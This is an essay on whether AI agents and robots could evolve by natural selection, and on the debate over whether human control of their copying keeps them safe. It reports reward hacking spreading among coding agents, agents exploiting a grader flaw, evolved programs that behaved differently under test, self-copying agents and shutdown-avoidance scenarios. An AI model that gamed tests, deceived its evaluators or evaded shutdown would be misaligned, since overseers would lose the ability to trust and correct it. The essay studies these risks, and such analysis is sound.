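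This was difficult because Thompson gave the circuit no clock, and a signal passes through a cell in a few billionths of a second, about 100,000 times faster than the tones repeat. Many people thought it couldn't be done. Each generation had 50 circuits, and the computer loaded each one onto the chip, played it ten half-second tones and measured the output. The experiment ran for 5,000 generations over two to three weeks. By about generation 4,100, the best circuit made no visible errors.

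Thompson then held the outputs of as many cells as possible constant without affecting the circuit's performance, and found that only 32 cells mattered. Several of these had no connection to the circuit's output, yet the circuit performed worse when he held them constant. They probably affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic fields.

Thompson tested every circuit on the physical chip from the start, so these effects could always change the score. No program escaped from a digital world, though people sometimes tell the story that way. In a simulator that included only the rules of digital logic, the unconnected cells could not have affected the score, so selection could not have used them.

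The circuit also shows that evolution selects for performance only under the conditions of the test. It worked perfectly over the ten-degree range of temperatures during the experiment, but began to make errors when Thompson warmed the chip to 43 °C or cooled it to 23.5 °C. When he moved the best circuit to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another 100 generations there restored perfect performance.

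### Skill, problem-solving and the drive to survive

Saying that simulated evolution transfers to the real world can mean that a robot keeps a skill such as walking, a general ability to solve problems, or a drive to survive or spread. The evidence that skills transfer is fairly good, but we can infer little from it about the drive.

#### Skill

A skill can carry over if the real world is similar enough to the conditions in which the skill evolved. Researchers often achieve this by making those conditions more varied. Thompson planned to test each circuit on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and voltages, so that a circuit could do well only by relying on what the chips had in common. Engineers who train robots in simulation likewise vary friction, weight and motor strength between trials. A robot that can cope with thousands of slightly different simulated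 floors may also cope with a real one.

Bacteria again offer a parallel. Twelve populations of *E. coli* that had adapted to one laboratory environment could use fewer carbon sources than before, but they outcompeted their ancestor in four environments new to them. Adapting to one environment can therefore destroy some abilities and improve others that happen to be useful elsewhere.

A physical robot can also correct the simulator's mistakes through trial and error. Lehman and colleagues describe a 2015 experiment in which researchers evolved a large collection of gaits for a simulated six-legged robot, varying how much each foot touched the ground. In one gait, the robot turned over and walked on its elbows, keeping all six feet off the ground, which the researchers had assumed was impossible. When the physical robot was damaged, such as by a broken leg, it tried gaits from the collection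 and in less than two minutes found one that worked.

Newer systems can also redesign the robot's body. In the *RoboBuilder* experiments, AI agents redesigned robots that had failed to cross a real course, and most of the new versions that people built got across. So the reality gap alone no longer gives much reassurance, at least for simple movements, because engineers can often close it and have strong reasons to do so.

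Many robot skills are still narrow. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, trained a program that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. It succeeded in 96.2% of trials on a standard set of simulated tasks. A version trained without the instructions succeeded in 92.3%, presumably because the opening scene usually showed what the task was. The paper also cites tests in which small changes to the camera angle or the robot's starting position cut the success rates of published programs of this type by more than half. Rearranging the objects reduced success almost to zero.

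#### General problem-solving

A general ability to solve problems would be more robust, because it wouldn't depend on one camera angle or one kind of floor. But selection doesn't favour a general ability when a simple trick scores just as well. In an example from Lehman and colleagues, researchers wanted to evolve networks that could learn which objects were safe to eat. The safe objects changed in every generation, so the networks had to learn them afresh. Some of the evolved networks scored very well but ignored almost everything they sensed. The researchers had always alternated food and poison, so a network could succeed by eating every second object.

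Randomising the order solved that problem. But general problem-solving is the easiest way to do well in a simulated world only if that world is varied and difficult, and Stepney's flat grids are far from that. Today's most capable AI systems got much of their general ability from training on human text and code, so they didn't have to evolve it in a simulated world. Gao and colleagues connected such a model to a physical robot with two arms. The model writes programs that plan the robot's actions, check the results and try again after a failure. It completed most of the tabletop tasks they set.

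Evolution may therefore contribute much less of the intelligence than sceptics and worriers assume. If so, the important question is whether, after engineers have produced the robots' abilities in other ways, simulated evolution would give them a drive to survive or spread.

#### A drive to survive or spread

A machine's skills don't determine what it will use them for. Some of Sims's creatures evolved to swim or walk towards a light, and Sims could make them flee from it by reversing the signals from their light sensors, without changing their bodies or control networks.

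A simulated walker evolves to stay upright because a fall ends its trial. If engineers put its program in a physical robot, the robot will probably try to keep its balance when someone pushes it, which could look like self-preservation. But nothing in the walker's evolution would lead the robot to resist being switched off, because no walker ever left more copies by doing that.

Tierra and Avida have the opposite combination, since their organisms have a strong tendency to spread but no skill useful outside. An accident in Avida shows how far this tendency can go. Ofria, one of Avida's creators, wanted to study how organisms cope with harmful mutations and needed to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. After every mutation, the system paused, measured the new organism's copying speed in a separate test environment, and deleted the organism if it was faster than its parent.

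The copying speed stayed level for a while and then began to rise again. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. Some organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they recognised these inputs, so they seemed harmless. In the normal environment, they copied themselves faster than their parents did.

Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment, so the organisms could no longer tell the two apart. Copying speeds still rose, because organisms evolved to perform the speed-boosting tasks only some of the time. One that performed a task half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and if it passed, about half of its descendants could copy faster. Ofria finally solved the problem by measuring copying speeds in the normal environment and deleting any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

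This result is worrying for anyone who plans to use tests to keep machines safe as they evolve. Selection produced faster copying despite a human attempt to prevent it, even though the programs were tiny and had no information about Ofria or the purpose of the test. But the organisms responded to particular numbers in Avida's virtual processor and could not have run anywhere else.

None of these experiments produced a drive to survive or spread that evolved in simulation and then operated in the real world, but that doesn't prove it can't happen. For example, engineers might train simulated robots in rooms where someone sometimes presses an off switch, and robots that avoid the switch might complete more tasks and leave more copies. If the switch is always a red button in the same corner, the robots may evolve only to stay away from that corner, which would be harmless elsewhere. With thousands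 of rooms and many ways of being switched off, they may need something closer to a general ability to recognise and avoid a shutdown. That ability could carry over to real switches, just as training on varied simulated floors helps a robot walk on real ones.

A drive that evolved in simulation could carry over to the real world if the simulation rewarded it, the simulated threats were varied enough, and the machine had the skills to act on it there. The walkers lacked the reward, while Tierra's programs had something like it but lacked the skills. Engineers could in principle combine the reward and the skills by accident.

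### When "virtual" stops being the right word

A simulation can also have real consequences when people connect it to factories, robots or other computers. In the hybrid system that Nitschke and Eiben describe, a machine can build a physical twin of a simulated robot from the robot's file.

If simulated scores decide which robots a factory builds, success in the simulation leads to more physical offspring. But selection would favour whatever raises the simulated score, including tricks that work only in the simulator, such as sinking into the floor. A factory that relied on the simulator alone might fill a site with robots that hardly move.

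The outcome changes if the physical robots' results affect which files the program copies next. Suppose a computer simulates 1,000 designs in each round and a factory builds the best 100. Ten of these have the charger routine, which made no difference in the simulation. Of the robots with the routine, 80% complete a week of real work, compared with 40% of the others, and the program copies only the files of robots that complete the week. Eight robots with the routine and 36 without it succeed, so the routine's share rises from 10% to 18%. If the same thing happens each round, its share reaches 64% after four rounds.

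In this example, nine in ten designs never leave the simulator. Selection still strongly favours a trait that is useful only in the real world, because every lineage has to pass the physical test. Calling such a system "mostly simulated" would therefore be misleading about which traits evolve.

Gao's team want real results to influence later systems in a related way. Their software records what the robot did and whether it worked, and records that pass an independent check can become training data for the next model. So far, they have shown that a retrained model improves on simulated household tasks, and they call this evidence preliminary. This learning happens under human control and doesn't need a population of competing robots. But if the training included records from physical robots, actions that succeed in the real world would help shape the next model, and the charger routine would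 no longer be useless.

An AI agent doesn't need a body for this to happen. If its training tasks include a live website, a working email account or files on a computer that other people use, its actions have real effects, and some of those effects will change its score. Training will favour the effects that raise the score, whether or not the task's designers thought of them. The board-game network, for example, crashed its opponents just by making an unusual move. An agent with access to many tools would have many more ways to raise its score.

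Ray avoided all of these connections by confining Tierra's programs to a virtual computer. He also doubted that they would have evolved much in the code of a real computer, where almost any random change produces a program that doesn't work. A language model that rewrites a program can avoid most of these failures, and the program it produces can run on any suitable computer.

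## Can software evolve on real computers before any robot does?

AI agents, which are language models with tools such as a browser or an email account, already act in the real world, and copying one takes minutes and doesn't require a factory. The sceptical argument leaves out programs like these, which run on ordinary networked computers. It covers only physical robots, which are hard to copy, and simulated creatures, which rarely affect anything outside their simulation.

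These programs also face real scarcity. Tierra's programs competed for processor time that Ray gave them for free, but an agent on a rented server uses electricity, storage and computing that someone has to pay for. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, give the condition under which an agent could pay its own way:

E[R] ≥ C

Here E[R] is the agent's expected revenue over some period, and C is the cost of running it, including the model, the server, other online services, payment fees and failed attempts.

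Suppose two agents each earn $10 a day, and a new copy costs $30 to set up. Agent A costs $8 a day to run and agent B costs $7. A can afford a copy every 15 days and B every 10, so if all their copies do the same, after 60 days there are 16 of A and 64 of B. If so many agents then offer the same service that earnings fall to $7.50 a day, each A loses 50 cents a day while each B still makes a profit, so B replaces A without anyone deciding that it should.

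Software evolution doesn't depend on how many robots exist. A variant with a 1% advantage needs 2,800 generations to spread through a million robots, which would take 14,000 years. Programs that copy themselves every ten minutes would go through that many generations in 19 days. Agents that have to earn the money for each copy would be much slower: at ten days per generation, they would need 77 years. Programs could avoid that wait only by using other people's computers without paying, as computer viruses do.

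### Which of Lewontin's conditions hold?

An agent's genotype is the set of files a computer uses to start it: the model, its instructions, its stored memories and its tools. The running program is the phenotype.

Such programs can easily vary, as evolution requires. Two agents with the same model can have different instructions or memories, and some agents can rewrite their own code. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares this to how bacteria can pick up resistance genes from unrelated bacteria instead of waiting for the right mutation. A language model could likewise predict which function it lacks and find code that provides it.

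Inheritance holds as long as each copy receives its parent's files. It is weaker for agents that rely on a model on a company's servers. They can pass on their instructions and memories, but when the company replaces the model, every line of agents that uses it changes at once. The rented model is also a vitamin part, because the agents can't copy it and the company can withhold it.

Most agents don't meet the condition that some reproduce more than others. People start them for a task and close them afterwards, so an agent that does well doesn't leave more copies unless someone decides to make them. Boudry uses this in *What Does AI Want?* to argue that today's models don't deceive people in the way that animals deceive one another, because successful deception helps an animal spread its genes but doesn't affect how far a language model spreads.

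Some developers have tried to add this missing condition. Bankless describes the Automaton, an open-source agent template from 2026 that has to earn enough to pay for its computing or stop running. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) gives its agents a budget that works like a metabolism. Spore.fun, which Hu and Rong (2025) followed for several months for *Spore in the Wild*, seems to be the closest anyone has come to a full evolutionary experiment.

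Each agent in Spore.fun issues its own cryptocurrency token, promotes it on the social network X and pays for its computing with the proceeds. If the token's total value reaches $500,000, the agent can have offspring. Each offspring receives a copy of its parent's settings file with random changes, for example to how often it posts. An agent that doesn't reach the threshold in time shuts itself down.

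In principle, this meets all three conditions, with real money and on real computers. But the original agent had only 13 descendants over four generations, and by May 2025 only the original was still running. That is far too few descendants to tell selection from luck, and luck mattered a great deal. Speculators rushed to buy the tokens of the first two offspring, Adam and Eve, almost as soon as they appeared, before the agents' settings could have made much difference.

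Hu and Rong also describe an arms race with automated traders, which bought up new tokens at launch and left too little for other buyers. The developers made later generations launch their tokens in ways that were harder to exploit, so the agents didn't evolve this defence themselves. Adam and Eve had identical settings but different conversations with people online. Adam posted that it wanted no human involvement in its offspring, while Eve welcomed it. Here too, one of the developers made the change, by writing separate rules for their descendants. The developers could also switch off any agent, and X could suspend its account.

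Qu and colleagues list further obstacles for agents that try to support themselves, such as identity checks, scams, and the loss of income sources. The researchers expect early versions of these agents to share their income with their developers. A developer who shares an agent's wallet could stop it from reproducing by withdrawing the money.

AI systems have copied themselves in tests from 2025 and 2026, but copying alone isn't evolution. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for the skills that self-copying requires. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, success rates rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years, though AISI thought the models unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions. This judgement may already be out of date, because AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* relies on results from 2025, and in July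 2026 Müller and colleagues described the models' abilities as improving at an alarming rate.

### What computer viruses can tell us

Computer viruses and worms have been copying themselves without permission since the 1980s, in what Boudry calls a natural experiment. The number of computers they can spread on has grown to billions, yet they haven't taken over the internet. Defenders have always adapted before a new virus reached every computer, and Boudry expects the same if AI systems ever start to multiply without human control.

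*Malware "Ecology" Viewed as Ecological Succession* (Smith, 2014) finds that malicious software and antivirus programs drove each other's development over 25 years, much as living species do. But people wrote most of the changes on both sides. Iliopoulos, Ször and Adami (2011) report in *Darwin Inside the Machines* that attackers created more than 700,000 new malicious programs in 2007 alone. As far as they knew, people had engineered all of them. Some viruses altered their own code as they spread, but this changed only how the code looked, not what it did.

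Ray doubted that programs could evolve much in ordinary computer code, and measurements of random changes support him. In systems built for digital evolution, such as Avida, a mutated program still works in anywhere from several per cent to tens of per cent of cases. Iliopoulos and colleagues put the figure for ordinary processor code at fractions of a per cent. If one change in five is harmless, a program survives three random changes in a row about once in 125 tries, compared with once in eight million if only one change in 200 is harmless.

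There were exceptions. An error in Microsoft Word randomly corrupted viruses that spread through documents and created thousands of variants, many of which could probably still copy themselves. In another case, accidental damage to a virus left it able to reproduce but hid it from most antivirus scanners, which must have helped it spread. Nobody chose that variant, and its copies inherited the change. So software has already evolved by natural selection on real computers, if only a little. But in 2011, Iliopoulos and colleagues knew of no malware that kept evolving by itself.

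Malware had a large population and very short generations. In a laboratory experiment, *E. coli* bacteria took about 31,500 generations to evolve the ability to feed on citrate, and a program that copied itself once a minute would get through that many in 22 days. But useful variants of malware were too rare, and capable AI could make them more common. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) showed in a laboratory that a worm driven by AI can adapt to each target, whereas older worms relied on a fixed set of flaws. This is evolution only if the copies pass on what worked and some of them spread better as a result. Even if it isn't evolution, it means that forty years without a catastrophe are little evidence about programs that can redesign themselves.

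Boudry has a better argument, which came from a reader. Every processor has an owner who wants to use it for something else, so a self-improving AI would have to steal so much computing power that it could hardly stay hidden. This is convincing for a system that trains new models, because training takes enormous computing power, but less so for one that keeps the same model and changes only its instructions and tools, as Spore.fun's agents did.

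### Cheating that spreads by imitation

Behaviour can also spread between agents that never copy themselves. Vaid (2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution fails. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test, so an honest agent had to fail it or report it.

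Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a file that showed their teammates' code and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting a cheat only partly stopped it from spreading. When an AI reviewer turned down all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and not every model behaved this way. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time.

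Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours, and planted one agent that always cheated. On one problem, the share of cheaters among the other agents rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, while the rest did so 2% of the time. Warnings from honest agents kept the share of cheaters at 12%.

Cheating can also start and spread without a planted cheater. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) quotes a DeepMind report on 100 agents that worked together on 71 open problems. After 57 minutes they had solved 37, and then one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. The agents shared a way to exploit it through their common library, and within 27 minutes they had got the other 34 problems marked as solved.

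The cause of the spread is harder to identify in some other incidents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes agents that picked up exploits from a message board, but they would probably not have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Vaid's experiments avoid this problem because Vaid chose which agents saw a cheat.

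Imitation is inheritance of a kind, since agents come to resemble the ones whose work they saw. The full form of Price's equation shows why it isn't yet natural selection. It adds a term for offspring that differ from their parents:

Δz = cov(v, z) + E(vδ)

Here δ is the average difference between an agent's successors and the agent itself, and E is the population average. Each place in Vaid's networks had one agent in every round, whatever that agent did, so every agent had a relative fitness v of 1 and the covariance was zero. The whole 0.19 increase in the share of cheaters came from the second term, because agents changed their behaviour and cheaters did not leave more successors than honest agents.

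We could instead treat the cheat as the thing that multiplies, and some cheats did spread better than others. Agents copied a cheat written by another agent in 48 of 84 cases, but copied one written by the experimenters in only 11 of 84. But selection could improve cheats over time only if the differences between them survived as they passed from agent to agent. In Vaid's first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own code, so only the idea of the cheat spread.

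The habit didn't last long either. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39% versus 32%. On a second problem in the networks, none of 3,055 agents cheated. The habit might last longer if accepted cheats entered a shared memory or the training data for later models, but Vaid leaves that open.

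*A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* uses simulations to argue that a population can evolve by natural selection even when none of its members reproduce, if interactions with the environment change which variants are present. Vaid's agents wouldn't meet even this weaker standard, because no agent lost its place for being honest.

### From programs to robots

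A single control program can run thousands of robots, so selection among programs could change a whole fleet without any robot having offspring. In mEDEA, programs already compete for robot bodies, but a program can spread only when robots meet. Over a network, a program could reach every robot in a fleet at once.

Imagine a company that has 10,000 warehouse robots and rents control programs from several suppliers. Its software automatically assigns more robots to whichever program earns the most per robot. A new program starts with 100 robots, and the ratio of its robots to all the others grows by 5% a week. It will control half of the fleet after about 94 weeks. If each weekly increase instead required a new generation of robots, and each generation took five years, the same change would take about 470 years. If the program earns more partly because its robots don't stop for inspections,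 more of the fleet will skip inspections as the program spreads.

This is still human-controlled selection, because the company chose earnings as the score and can change it. It would become uncontrolled if programs could install themselves on robots without anyone's approval. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) suggests five things to check when judging whether an AI system could become a lineage. Three match Lewontin's conditions. The other two are whether the system can create new copies by itself and what it can reach, including cloud computers and robots.

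To reach a robot over the internet, the program would need permission to change the robot's software, and a manufacturer can block any update it hasn't digitally signed. The program would also have to suit that robot's motors and sensors, since one that drives a wheeled cart wouldn't work in a machine with legs.

Even with full access, the program would depend on people to run the power grid, the network and the data centres, and to supply spare parts. If a tenth of the working robots broke down for good each year and nobody replaced them, a fleet of 10,000 would shrink to about 3,500 in ten years, however well its control program had evolved.

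## Does human choice of which machines are copied keep them safe?

As long as robots and programs depend on people for electricity, parts and computers, people can decide which of them multiply. "Human oversight" can mean this control or watching what the machines do, and people can have one without the other. If the owners of the mine watch their robots on camera day and night but can't stop them from building more, they don't control selection among the robots. The manufacturer of a robot vacuum cleaner decides which model the factory makes next, even if nobody watches the machine clean an empty flat.

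The oversight that matters for evolution is control over reproduction, so watching machines helps only if people use what they see to decide which ones get copied. Boudry and Friederich also ask who controls reproduction, a test biologists commonly apply to domestic animals. House cats live with people, but most choose their own mates, so biologists often regard them as only partly domesticated.

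### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks doubts that human choice would keep AI safe, because the people choosing are in competition with one another. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Companies and armies that use the most effective AI agents beat their rivals, which then have to copy those agents or fail.
2. Since AI agents also vary and resemble the agents they came from, Lewontin's conditions hold, and they will evolve by natural selection.
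3. Natural selection usually favours selfishness, meaning behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it.
4. The most influential agents will therefore tend to be selfish.

Hendrycks compares an agent told never to break the law with one told not to get caught breaking it. The second agent has every option the first has, plus some profitable illegal ones, so a company that uses it will often do better. Similarly, a company that is cutting back is more likely to switch off an agent that is easy to switch off than one it has built into its daily operations.

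Hendrycks argues that competition already works against safety, and cites the history of AI as evidence. People could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Later systems learned for themselves and performed better, but their makers understood them less. This shows that developers will give up a property that helps with safety, the ability to understand a program, for better performance. It doesn't show that the newer programs were selfish, and a chess program can only play chess even if nobody understands how it works.

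### How Darwinian is the evolution of AI?

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but they argue that these conditions are too weak to support the conclusion. They borrow the idea of "Darwinian spaces" from Godfrey-Smith, who places evolving populations along several dimensions instead of sorting them into those that evolve by natural selection and those that don't. Some of the dimensions are:

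- Fidelity: how accurately offspring inherit their parents' features.
- Smoothness: whether a small change in design usually makes a small difference to fitness. If most small changes are disastrous, a population can't improve step by step.
- Reproductive specialisation: whether only certain parts produce the next generation, as eggs and sperm do in animals.
- Dependence on intrinsic features: whether individuals succeed because of what they are like or because of luck.

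Animals score high on all four. An empire is a marginal case because it can grow at its neighbours' expense but has nothing that clearly counts as offspring. Most computer viruses are also marginal, because they multiply without varying.

Boudry and Friederich add another dimension, the mixing of lineages that happens when AI developers share improvements. But they care most about how far intelligent agents direct the process. People can direct variation by designing changes they expect to work, and selection by deciding what to keep. Boudry and Friederich think directing selection matters more, because even random variation will then lead towards what the selectors want.

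Human choice can change which traits spread. Suppose five of ten dogs bite people. If biting helps dogs in the wild guard food, the biters might leave 1.2 pups each and the others 0.8, and 60% of the next generation will bite. If breeders kill most of the biters, so that they leave 0.2 pups each and the others 1.8, only 10% will. Lewontin's conditions hold and Price's equation applies in both cases, but the breeders change the covariance between fitness and biting from positive to negative.

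Boudry and Friederich argue that "natural selection" changes its meaning between steps 2 and 3 of Hendrycks's argument. In step 2 it covers any process that meets Lewontin's conditions, including dog breeding, but in step 3 it has to mean blind selection, because only blind selection generally tends to produce selfish creatures. They are right, so we can infer almost nothing about what AI agents will be like from steps 1 and 2 alone. We also need to know what the people choosing the agents want, and whether they get it.

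Boudry and Friederich don't claim that domesticated machines are safe. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could breed robots to kill. Such robots would be dangerous even if people controlled every step of their reproduction.

### What do buyers select for?

Hendrycks could reply that competition determines which machines people choose. A company might prefer a cautious robot but buy a reckless one because its rivals have done so. Boudry and Friederich answer that aviation and nuclear power both became safer under competition. Airlines compete for passengers who want to fly safely, and the 1988 Lockerbie bombing, which exposed serious security failures at Pan Am, contributed to the company's bankruptcy. Nuclear reactors now cause very few deaths for the energy they produce, although critics expected competition to wear down safety standards.

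Much of the safety in both industries came from regulation. Failures were easy to see, and the public could blame a particular company. A buyer has less reason to avoid a robot whose faults are rare, hard to trace or harmful only to other people. Boudry and Friederich themselves give two reasons why AI may be harder to regulate than aircraft or reactors. It has far more uses, so it can go wrong in more ways, and its makers don't understand how it works. They add that plant breeders didn't understand genetics either, and sometimes produced poisonous potatoes by accident. People can therefore breed successfully without understanding what they breed, but they can also get traits they didn't select for.

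Hendrycks also argues that an agent might behave well in tests and selfishly afterwards. Boudry and Friederich find this close to circular, since an agent that hides its selfishness must already be selfish. They add that a Darwinian version of the argument requires selfishness to build up over many generations without the designers noticing and selecting against it, and they know of no compelling reason to expect that.

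Selection can produce deceptive behavior without a plan, so the charge of circularity applies only to agents that plan their deception. The organisms in Ofria's Avida experiment had no motives, yet they evolved to copy themselves slowly in the test and quickly elsewhere. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 robot designs are harmful, and that 10 of the harmful ones behave well under test conditions. Testing removes the other 90, which cuts the harmful share from 10% to about 1%, but it can't detect the harmful designs that remain. If those designs do their jobs so well that people copy them 10% more than the safe ones in each round, they will make up half the population after about 47 rounds. The designers could prevent this by noticing the harm in use or changing the test, if they do so quickly enough.

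### What happens if people lose control?

If AI systems reproduced without supervision and competed for computing power or money over many generations, Boudry and Friederich, like Hendrycks, would expect them to become animal-like agents that seek dominance and resist being switched off. To illustrate the danger, they quote a scenario by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos called Robotic Park. An army walls off ten thousand square miles of jungle, where millions of robots fight for control of a factory, and the winners use its 3D printers to make offspring. Although people built the park to produce deadly robots, they don't choose which robots win.

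One reader of Boudry's essay points out that feral dogs still differ from wolves. They wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them, because their ancestors were domestic. Escaped machines might likewise keep some of the docility that people had selected for. This could delay the danger, but a trait that no longer helps its bearers tends to disappear, as the unused charger routine did, and it will disappear faster if it hinders reproduction.

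Boudry and Friederich also allow that advanced AI might escape human control by planning its own successors rather than evolving blindly. They see no reason to expect selfishness to evolve in that case. But this is reassuring only if the AI chooses successors that are good for people. If several such AIs competed for the same chips, selection could still act among them, however carefully each one planned.

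### Does breeding for intelligence erode control?

In April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry published *Evolvable AI* in PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. They accept that their "breeder" scenario is safer than their "ecosystem" scenario, as Open Forum notes, but they don't think it is safe enough.

The main argument against relying on human choice is that developers select AI for cognitive ability, and humans control other species largely by being cleverer. Farmers have bred animals for traits such as milk or fur, which don't affect whether the farmer can control them. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, says that selecting for cognitive ability will make AI systems better at deceiving people and more likely to escape.

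Boudry replies that people have selected chess computers for ability for decades, and that these programs now far surpass every grandmaster but have become no harder to control. Boudry argues that greater ability doesn't bring a drive to dominate.

Chess is a poor test of whether selecting for intelligence makes machines harder to control, because even a better chess program has no way to interfere with its off switch. An agent that writes software might find a way, and a more skilled one would find more. But Boudry is right that being able to escape doesn't give a machine a reason to. Müller and colleagues have a good case that selection for intelligence makes a loss of control more damaging if it happens. To show that it also makes a loss of control more likely, they would need a reason for the machine to resist people. Whether such a reason can arise without evolution is a separate question.

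### Are many breeders still breeders?

Müller and colleagues also object that Boudry and Friederich imagine one breeder in charge. They think the spread of AI models whose files are public looks more like ecology than farming, because anyone can copy and modify such a model, and its many users, hobbyists and sellers all influence which versions spread.

Boudry argues that people have always bred plants and animals without central control. Medieval crops and most dog breeds came from the separate choices of thousands of people, who often were not thinking about breeding at all. Boudry also argues that having many breeders with different tastes makes it less likely that every line will evolve towards the same selfish type.

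That last argument holds only if breeders select differently for the trait that matters. Warehouse owners and farmers want very different robots, but neither wants a robot that keeps stopping work to wait for a person's approval. If thousands of buyers independently choose robots that stop less often, robots will become harder to interrupt in every industry, even if nobody intends it. Darwin called such unintended breeding "unconscious selection" and placed it between deliberate breeding and natural selection.

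Another objection is that selection happens in several stages. A company may select for docility, but platforms may then favour programs that hold people's attention, and criminals may favour programs that evade filters. These effects multiply. If a company's tests remove half the programs with a harmful trait, but users copy the survivors three times as often as other programs, the trait still becomes 1.5 times as common relative to the rest each round.

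Boudry doesn't dispute that this could happen, but calls it breeding by people with bad intentions. Tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive, and the harm can be explained without selfish cigarettes evolving. This fairly describes where the harm comes from, but it doesn't make the company's control over its machines any more effective, since the company no longer decides which copies spread.

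### Rare failures and precaution

Boudry made a shorter version of these arguments in a letter to PNAS, and the journal published a reply by Müller and colleagues on 2 July 2026. They argue that even controlled breeding can go wrong, because tests of complex AI will inevitably be "phenotypic". Testers can see what a system does but can't tell from its design what it would do in every situation, so they may miss rare catastrophic failures.

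A robot that fails dangerously once in 100,000 tasks has a 99% chance of getting through 1,000 test tasks without a failure. Testers would need to run about 300,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A fleet of 10,000 such robots, each doing 100 tasks a day, would have about ten dangerous failures every day.

Boudry concedes that this is probably true and carries some risk, but replies that it was also true of all domestication until recently. Breeders chose dogs by their looks and behaviour for thousands of years without knowing anything about their genes. This shows that breeding by outward traits can work, but it doesn't answer the point about rare failures. A dog with a rare fault may bite one person, but if a million robots run the same control program, they all have the same fault, and the right conditions could trigger it in all of them at once.

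According to the reply, deception gives AI systems leverage over people, which they could use to gain further abilities, including the ability to copy themselves with variation. A breeder scenario could then turn into an ecosystem scenario. Boudry's last answer is again that language models have no stake in deceiving anyone. But a false statement, whatever its cause, can mislead the person who decides whether to copy a system. If that led to uncontrolled copying, later systems could acquire such a stake.

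Müller and colleagues also invoke the precautionary principle from the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They go further than the declaration, arguing that people should base their response to the risk on the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. Boudry objects that forgoing a technology can also do harm, citing nuclear energy, genetically modified rice that prevents vitamin A deficiency, and the suspension of AstraZeneca's COVID vaccine. But Boudry also grants that a narrower principle against catastrophes may apply to AI, and supports a ban on releasing self-copying agents, so the two sides disagree more about the reason for a ban than about the ban itself.

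Müller and colleagues called a possible AI catastrophe a "Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the coronavirus's lineage had evolved in the wild for hundreds of millions of years, whereas people have always controlled the evolution of AI. Müller and colleagues replied that their comparison was about regulation, since people already knew how new diseases could reach humans and could have done more to prevent it. Boudry doubts that anyone knew all the routes, and the two sides never settled the argument. We cannot tell from either answer how long AI would have to evolve in the wild before it became dangerous.

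### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Both sides discuss the same real system, a program that improves AI agents for writing software. It is named after a theoretical machine, proposed by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, that would rewrite its own code only after proving mathematically that the change was an improvement. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* explains that such proofs are impractical, so the company and a laboratory at the University of British Columbia built a version that tries out changes and measures the results.

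The process starts with one coding agent, which uses a language model to read and write code. The program then repeats these steps:

1. It picks an agent from an archive of all those worth keeping.
2. It tells a language model to make one change to that agent's code, and asks for a version that is new and interesting as well as better, according to Slashdot's *AI Improves At Improving Itself Using an Evolutionary Trick*.
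3. It tests the new agent on programming problems.
4. If the new agent works well enough, it joins the archive and can become a parent.

The problems come from two standard collections. SWE-bench contains software faults that the agent has to repair, and Polyglot is a set of exercises in several programming languages. The Decoder's *Sakana AI's Darwin-Gödel Machine evolves by rewriting its own code* reports that the success rate rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot.

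Müller and colleagues think systems like this are moving closer to an ecosystem scenario. The search is open-ended, and it improves the agents' ability to write code, which they also need to produce the next generation. Boudry classifies this as breeding because people chose the problems, and success on them largely determines which agents have offspring. No agent reproduces by itself outside the experiment. Zhang and colleagues (2025) say in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that they ran all their experiments with precautions such as human oversight and a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits what a program can reach.

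The two sides focus on different parts of the process. Machines now supply the variation, but people still set the standard for selection. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) distinguishes Darwinian evolution, where selection acts on existing variants, from Lamarckian evolution, where later agents inherit what earlier ones learned, and from "agent-directed" evolution, where the agents control how much effort goes into searching for improvements. An AI system could become much more agent-directed while people still decided which versions to keep.

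Boudry is right about the Darwin Gödel Machine as it stands, if the test is who controls reproduction. If the researchers stop the program, the agents stop multiplying. But the researchers' control depends on the agents being unable to change the score or the archive. One of GenProg's evolved programs got a perfect score by deleting the files with the correct answers, and a capable coding agent would be much better at finding such a method. If an agent could write its own score, people would still have chosen the problems, but their choice would no longer decide which agents were copied. The sandbox therefore helps to keep people in charge of selection, as well as protecting other computers.

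### Machines that build machines for sale

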